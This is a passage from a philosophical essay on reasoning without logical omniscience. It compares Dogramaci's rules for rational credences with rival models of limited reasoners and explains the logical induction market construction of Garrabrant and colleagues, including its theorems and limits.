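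Elga and Rayo do not discuss Harman's condition about interest, but it works against their argument in the ordinary case. A person who has thought about some axioms and a remote theorem, but never about the 49 statements between them, is not required to have any credence in those statements, so none of the fifty requirements applies.

If the person has the whole chain on one page and is considering all of it, every requirement applies, and the last credence must be at least as high as the first. This is much less absurd than omniscience, since the person is looking at a proof, but it could still be too strict for people who make slips. Someone who is 90% confident in the first statement and allows an independent 1% chance of error at each of the fifty steps should be only about 54% confident that the statement is true and every step is sound (0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54). Dogramaci could reply that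 a person with a real reason to fear a slip is not in a position to know that every step holds.

A harder case puts the statements on separate cards in random order. The person reads each card and forms a credence, but never compares two neighbouring statements. They have considered all 51 statements and could know of any neighbouring pair that one entails the other. As Dogramaci words it, the static norm therefore applies to all fifty pairs at once, and the person must respect connections that nobody has noticed. The dynamic norm doesn't require this, because the person never considers two neighbours at the same time. Once they do, it requires them to repair that pair, but not yet the rest of the chain. The static norm should therefore cover only propositions that a person has considered *together*, the standard Dogramaci uses for the Linda problem.

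The condition also covers questions in which a person *ought* to be interested. An engineer ought to be interested in whether a bridge will hold, and the answer may follow, in fifty simple steps, from what the engineer already knows. If the engineer ought to be interested in every step, it would be irrational not to have finished the calculation already. Dogramaci's wording avoids this result because it requires belief only in what follows by a simple step or in a way the person recognises. But then an engineer who leaves the plans in a drawer for a year breaks no rule of reasoning, and Dogramaci would have to say that the engineer's fault is practical.

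Dogramaci responds briefly in print to a 2016 draft of Elga and Rayo's paper. He calls both their objection to Hacking and their solution sensible, and hopes that others will combine the two views. He also gave them a counterexample to a simple version of their model, which requires people's credences to obey the laws of probability for the sentences they are attending to and for simple compounds of them. Suppose a poker player is wondering whether the next card from a shuffled deck will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player has credences of 4/52 in an ace, 13/52 in a heart and 1/52 in the ace of hearts, so the model requires a credence of 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52 that the card will be an ace or a heart. But by many everyday standards, a player who has not done this sum could rationally have a different credence. Elga and Rayo accept the point, and expect that what is obvious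 to real people is too messy for a concise formula.

The example is also a problem for the companion paper. Its norm for exclusive propositions applies to anyone considering both p and q, even if they have not thought about "p or q". If we replace "a heart" with "a heart other than the ace", the norm requires the player to have a credence of 4/52 + 12/52 = 16/52 in the disjunction. The main paper adds the condition that the person is, or ought to be, interested in the disjunction. This excuses a player who has not thought about the disjunction, but not one who has thought about it and is slow at adding fractions.

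### Two ways to repair the same credences

Even when a requirement clearly applies, the rules may not determine how to meet it. Suppose a person knows that Smith and Jones cannot both get a job, and has credences of 0.3 that Smith will get it, 0.4 that Jones will, and 0.5 that one of them will. R2-a permits raising the 0.5 to 0.7. R2-b permits keeping the 0.5 and changing the other two credences until they add up to it. The person could subtract 0.1 from each, leaving 0.2 and 0.3, or keep the ratio between them, leaving about 0.21 and 0.29. Following both rules at once would raise the credence in the disjunction to 0.7 and lower the other two to a total of 0.5, so they still would not match.

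Dogramaci raises this problem himself and says he does not know the answer. He compares it to deciding, when there is evidence against q, whether to infer q by Modus Ponens or give up p.

The comparison is fair, and standard Bayesians have no better answer. Probabilism requires only that the three credences fit together, and Bayesians normally assume they already do before anyone conditionalizes. But the gap matters more for Dogramaci, who wants to explain why a credence is rational. Suppose the 0.5 rests on a reliable hint from the employer, while the 0.3 and 0.4 are little more than guesses. The person should keep the 0.5. R2-a permits 0.7 unless stronger evidence cancels the permission, so the evidence, more than the rule, explains why 0.5 is the rational credence. Without an account of when evidence cancels a permission, the rules explain only the easy cases.

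### Can a mathematical truth have a chance of 1/10?

On Dogramaci's account, a credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit of π is a 2 goes with a belief that the evidential chance is 1/10. This raises a problem that he does not discuss. If evidential chances obey the laws of probability, every mathematical truth has a chance of 1, and since the digit is a 2, the belief that the chance is 1/10 is false. If they do not, the belief may be true, but the chance of "p and q" may not equal the chance of p multiplied by the chance of q given p. R3 may then lead from true beliefs to a false one, which his rules are meant never to do.

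One compromise would let evidential chances obey the laws for "and", "or" and "not" while leaving facts of arithmetic open. The chance that the digit is a 2 could then be 1/10, and R3 would be safe. But every formula that a truth table can verify, including Peirce's Law, would have a chance of 1, so the first-year student who is reasonably unsure of that law would have a false belief about its chance.

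The simplest reply is that a false belief can be rational. A traveller who checks a normally reliable timetable may rationally believe that the train leaves at noon, even if it actually leaves at one. Similarly, it might be rational to infer from the frequency of 2s in π that the chance is 1/10, even if the chance is 1. Dogramaci already counts such inferences as fallible. R3 would still be valid, because validity concerns only what follows from true premises.

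This reply makes the account consistent, but it does not help people who understand evidential chance well. Like Amy with her package, anyone who knows that evidential chances obey the laws and that mathematics settles the digit cannot rationally believe that the chance is 1/10. A credence of 1/10 would then be rational for a schoolchild but irrational for a philosopher of probability. Dogramaci could avoid the problem by dropping the link and keeping his first thesis, which concerns only whether reasoning followed the correct rules. He would then need another explanation of how reasoning with credences can be valid.

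### Other models of limited reasoners

Elga and Rayo avoid the chain argument by giving up the assumption that a person has a single set of credences. Two people working on a crossword may both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one can access that information when looking for a six-letter word ending in MT. Elga and Rayo therefore pair each kind of situation with its own coherent set of credences. Each obvious entailment has to hold in situations where the person attends to the relevant sentences, but no single set has to respect them all. In their example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. He works out that its parts amount to "it is sunny", "it is windy" and "it is not both", so he declines. Unlike Dogramaci's rules, the model also covers the decision whether to think at all, since Watson can weigh the expected benefit of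 attending to another part of the sentence. But Watson may have no single credence in the sentence, which makes it harder to ask, as Dogramaci does, whether his credence is rational.

Pettigrew keeps a single set of credences and requires it to be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds that a person has not ruled out. Someone who has noticed no connection between A, B and C has eight worlds to consider and may have any credences in the three. Learning that C means "A or B" and that A and B exclude each other leaves three worlds, where only A, only B or neither holds, and the credence in C must now equal the sum of the other two. The person assigns the eight worlds weights that yield the old credences, deletes five worlds and scales up the weights of the rest. This does not settle the case of Smith and Jones, because different weights can yield the same old credences but different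 new ones. If the old credences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the three remaining worlds could have weights of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.15, which lead to a credence of 0.7 in C, or 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25, which lead to 0.5. Pettigrew does better on when to reason. Using a theorem of I. J. Good's, he argues that people should work out a logical truth if they expect it to improve their decisions enough to be worth the effort. A beginner may therefore doubt a law that a logic teacher could not rationally doubt. A being that could reason without effort would have to be logically omniscient, though Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that even a flawless logician should doubt a proof after learning that a drug had probably impaired her reasoning.

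Skipper and Bjerring's account is the closest to Dogramaci's. They describe an agent by a list of inference rules and the number of steps it can take. If q follows from p within that number of steps, the agent can reason to a credence in q at least as high as its credence in p. An agent limited to ten steps could get from the first statement in the chain to the eleventh, but not to the fifty-first in one go. Its credences do not have to respect any entailment before it reasons, so the chain argument does not apply. Berto and Jago object that the account covers what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that making every possible inference would clutter the mind, and that choosing among them falls outside formal theory. Dogramaci's condition about interest addresses that choice, and Skipper and Bjerring's limit on steps would give him a way to model "can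 know".

In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz argues that the hard cases are failures to access information that people already have. Suppose you make a chess move that lets your opponent checkmate you in two moves. A friend could explain how, one move at a time, and you would already know everything the friend said. It is hard to say what impossible situation you had taken seriously, since you presumably didn't think that the bishop couldn't move, and this counts against models like Pettigrew's. Dividing the mind into fragments is more promising, but people can often combine two or three facts and fail with seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that explains why. A limit on the number of steps would produce this pattern, but people also fail because information is in the wrong format or hard to find in memory.

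This diagnosis fits Dogramaci's account, since people who already have the information they need can make progress only by reasoning. It may also explain why "can know" is so hard to define. What you can know at a given moment depends on how your memory stores and retrieves information, and Schwarz warns that there may be no simple, general way to describe that.

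## How does the account compare with logical induction?

Hacking's weakened axioms apply once a person knows a logical truth, or knows that two propositions exclude each other. They don't settle what credence to have before then, and neither do Dogramaci's R1 and R2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) criticises Hacking's account for this gap and tries to fill it with a computable method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

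Researchers in this field want such probabilities because an agent must often act before its computations finish. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that plays a game against another program whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. With limited time to search for a proof, it treats a statement it almost proved the same as one that is plainly false. Ordinary probability theory does not solve this problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that satisfying the laws of probability itself takes computation, so we cannot expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey them.

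### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of ten cents corresponds to a probability of 0.1.

Each day, a slow deductive process adds theorems to a finite list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Every sentence of the language also has a price each day, and a computer must be able to calculate the whole sequence of prices.

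A trader is a program that produces an order each day to buy or sell shares at that day's prices. The order can depend on past and current prices, but it must vary continuously with them. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

To say when a trader beats the market, we need to value shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed by day n true. In each plausible world, the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value. The trader *exploits* the prices if these total values, taken across all days and all worlds plausible on each day,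 have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

A trader can exploit prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "p or q" is a theorem but neither p nor q can be proved. A trader spends $5 on ten shares in p at 20 cents each and ten in q at 30 cents each. Once "p or q" is on the list of proved sentences, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

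### Selling overpriced digits

Suppose each day brings a new claim that some remote digit of π is a 7. One claim in ten is true, but every new claim is priced at 20 cents. A trader that sells a share in each of a hundred claims takes in $20. Once the deductive process has settled them all, the trader pays out $1 for each true claim, or about $10 in total. It makes about 10 cents a share, and it can keep selling forever.

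Selling a share every day might still not count as exploitation, because proofs may arrive long after the claims do. Until then, there may be a plausible world in which every unsettled claim is true. In that world, a trader with n unsettled sales has received 20n cents and owes n dollars, so it is down 80n cents. If unsettled sales keep piling up, its possible losses have no limit. The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proof therefore sells one share, waits until the process has settled the claim, and then sells another. It never has more than 80 cents at risk, and it earns an average of ten cents on each settled claim.

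This works only if about one in ten of the claims *that the trader sells* is true. The trader would lose money if the digits happened to be 7s on exactly the days when it was free to sell. Unless something like that happens, no logical inductor can keep the price at 20 cents. It cannot keep the price at five cents either, because a trader could then profit by buying.

### Prices that no trader can beat

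There are infinitely many efficiently computable traders, so it is not obvious that there are prices none of them can exploit. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* pools their orders. It lists the traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and lets only the first n of them trade on day n. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy over its budget in some plausible world. Then it adds up the orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the copies can never lose more than $2 between them. If even one trader could exploit the prices, its winnings would eventually far exceed the others' losses, and the pool would exploit the prices too.

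The algorithm therefore only has to find prices that the pool cannot exploit. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of whatever the pool would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Since the pool's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gain never exceeds $1, so the pool does not exploit the prices, and neither does any trader.

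In logical induction, traders' orders must change continuously with prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. This trader would be right every time, and no price would stop it from trading.

### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the theory, such as Peano arithmetic, is consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that conflict with the theory. They then prove that every logical inductor has the following properties.

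The price of each sentence converges to a limit, because if it kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits obey the laws of probability, so every theorem ends up at 1, and no sentence ends up priced higher than any of its consequences. A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1.

These results make Dogramaci's suggestion about a relentless creature more precise. The prices converge to values that satisfy the laws of probability, though they need not satisfy those laws on any particular day.

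A logical inductor can learn a pattern among theorems before it has their proofs. If a program can write down the nth sentence of a series in time polynomial in n, and every sentence in the series is a theorem, then the price of the nth sentence *on day n* approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for a particular input by running the program, but this may take far more than n days for input n. Yet the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to 1 by day n, once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

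The theorem behind the toy case needs stronger conditions. A program must again be able to write down the series efficiently, and the theory must prove or disprove every claim in it. The claims must also be *pseudorandom* with some frequency p. This means that the proportion of truths approaches p in the whole series and in every infinite part of it that an efficient rule can pick out, even one that uses the market prices. (The exact definition also covers rules that give the claims weights between 0 and 1.) Under these conditions, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches p.

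The paper's digit example uses the Ack(n,n)th digit of π. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4,4) in full. If there is no efficient way to predict these digits, the price of "the Ack(n,n)th digit is a 7" on day n approaches 0.1. The example needs such remote digits because a computer can find the plain nth digit of π in time polynomial in n. A trader could therefore compute that digit by day n, and the price would have to approach the truth instead of 0.1.

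Finally, a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, because a trader can make only a finite profit from those days. For example, one could set every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of 1 + 1 = 2, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor.

### A credence and a sequence of prices

There seems to be no published comparison of logical induction with Dogramaci's account, so a comparison has to start from the two papers themselves.

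| | Dogramaci | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | One person's credence | An infinite sequence of prices |
| What it asks | Did the reasoning follow correct rules? | Can an efficient trader exploit the prices? |
| Source of the 1/10 | Direct inference, which is not among R1–R3 | Long-run frequency among pseudorandom claims |
| Propositions it covers | Those that a person is, or ought to be, interested in | Every sentence of a formal language |

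Suppose someone is 90% confident, for no reason, that the trillionth digit of π is a 7. Dogramaci can call this credence irrational because no correct rule led to it. The logical induction criterion doesn't rule it out, because the deductive process will refute this single sentence after finitely many days, and a logical inductor could give it any price before then. For the same reason, the criterion doesn't support a credence of 1/10 either. It also doesn't depend on how the prices were reached, so it can't capture the distinction between a proof and a lucky guess, which is central for Dogramaci.

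But Dogramaci's explicit rules don't supply the credence of 1/10 either. It comes from direct inference, which Dogramaci leaves aside because it is fallible. A familiar difficulty with direct inference is that the same digit belongs to many classes with different frequencies of 2s. Pseudorandomness suggests a way to choose among them. We could say that a frequency of 1/10 supports a credence of 1/10 as long as no rule the reasoner has time to apply puts the digit in a class with a different frequency of 2s. The trillionth digit meets this condition for someone with a pencil, but not for someone whose computer can run for months, because they can sort the digits by calculating them.

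Such a rule would partly explain when evidence cancels a permission, something Dogramaci says he cannot explain in general. It would make the rational credence depend on how much a person can compute, without requiring anyone to compute faster. But the theorem does not establish the rule for single cases, because it only concerns prices in the long run.

Logical induction also offers a kind of answer to the problem of Smith and Jones, who cannot both get the job. If we treat the credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 as prices, a trader can sell a share in each man's success for a total of 70 cents, buy a share in "Smith or Jones" for 50, and keep 20 cents whatever happens. This trade pushes the first two prices down and the third up. How far each price moves depends on the other traders' orders, and traders that have done well so far can place larger orders. Which credence changes most therefore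 depends partly on the traders' past success, which is closer to how evidence should work than a fixed formula would be. In the early days, though, the result depends mostly on the order in which the algorithm happens to list the traders.

### Bookmakers with limited time

Dogramaci rejects Dutch book arguments, while Garrabrant and colleagues build on them. They agree that the traditional version demands too much, because a bookmaker can exploit a bettor by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Hacking proposed considering only bookmakers who know no more than the bettor. Garrabrant and colleagues find his methods unsatisfactory but describe their own approach as similar in spirit.

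Logical induction differs from Hacking's approach in limiting the bookmaker's computing time instead of the bookmaker's knowledge. To avoid exploitation, the algorithm that sets the prices has to run more and more of the traders and then search for prices that defeat them all, which takes far more computation than any one trader can do, whereas Hacking's bettor only has to match the bookmaker's knowledge.

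The limited version avoids the objection that someone who is unsure about π cannot foresee the loss, since it no longer counts one bad bet about π against them. But it also allows any finite number of obvious mistakes, such as paying $1.02 for a sure dollar. Dogramaci can therefore accept all the theorems and still deny that they explain why a particular credence is rational.

### Interests and computing costs

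Logical induction has no counterpart to Harman's condition about interest. A logical inductor has to price every sentence of its language, however trivial. The algorithm does this by giving a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences each day and a price of 0 to all the others. If we read these prices as credences, most theorems start with a credence of 0, which means certainty that they are false. Dogramaci can say more naturally that a person who has never considered a proposition has no credence in it.

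Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the algorithm also doesn't choose which questions to work on, or "think about what to think about". They trace the demand for a theory that weighs the resources that thinking uses to Leonard Savage in 1967. Harman's condition at least specifies which questions people must not ignore, though not how long to spend on each.

A person can apply R3 with one multiplication, but nobody could use the algorithm in practice. It finds its prices by brute-force search, and there is no general way to calculate how long one must wait for a good price. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching both for a proof and for a price that was outside a margin after the day calculated for it. If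 the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its price would have a limit below 1, so we would eventually find such a price. But no mechanical procedure can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory like Peano arithmetic, so there is no general way to calculate these days.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal. The theory's basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in practical machine learning. Logical induction is therefore also an ideal, but a more modest one than Christensen's, since a computer can carry it out and it does not require certainty in every logical truth at any finite stage.

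### From prices to decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a related approach for agents that make decisions. They point out that assuming logical omniscience can lead to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as in games where other players predict its actions. In their theory, each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts the rewards for taking them. A rational agent must, roughly, test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that reliably deliver the high rewards they predict. They also prove a folk theorem, a result about which strategies such agents can settle into when they interact. Their theory thus covers action, unlike Dogramaci's rules for credences. But an agent can test a hypothesis infinitely often and still ignore it for a year, so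 an engineer who leaves the plans for a bridge in a drawer would not violate the theory's requirements.
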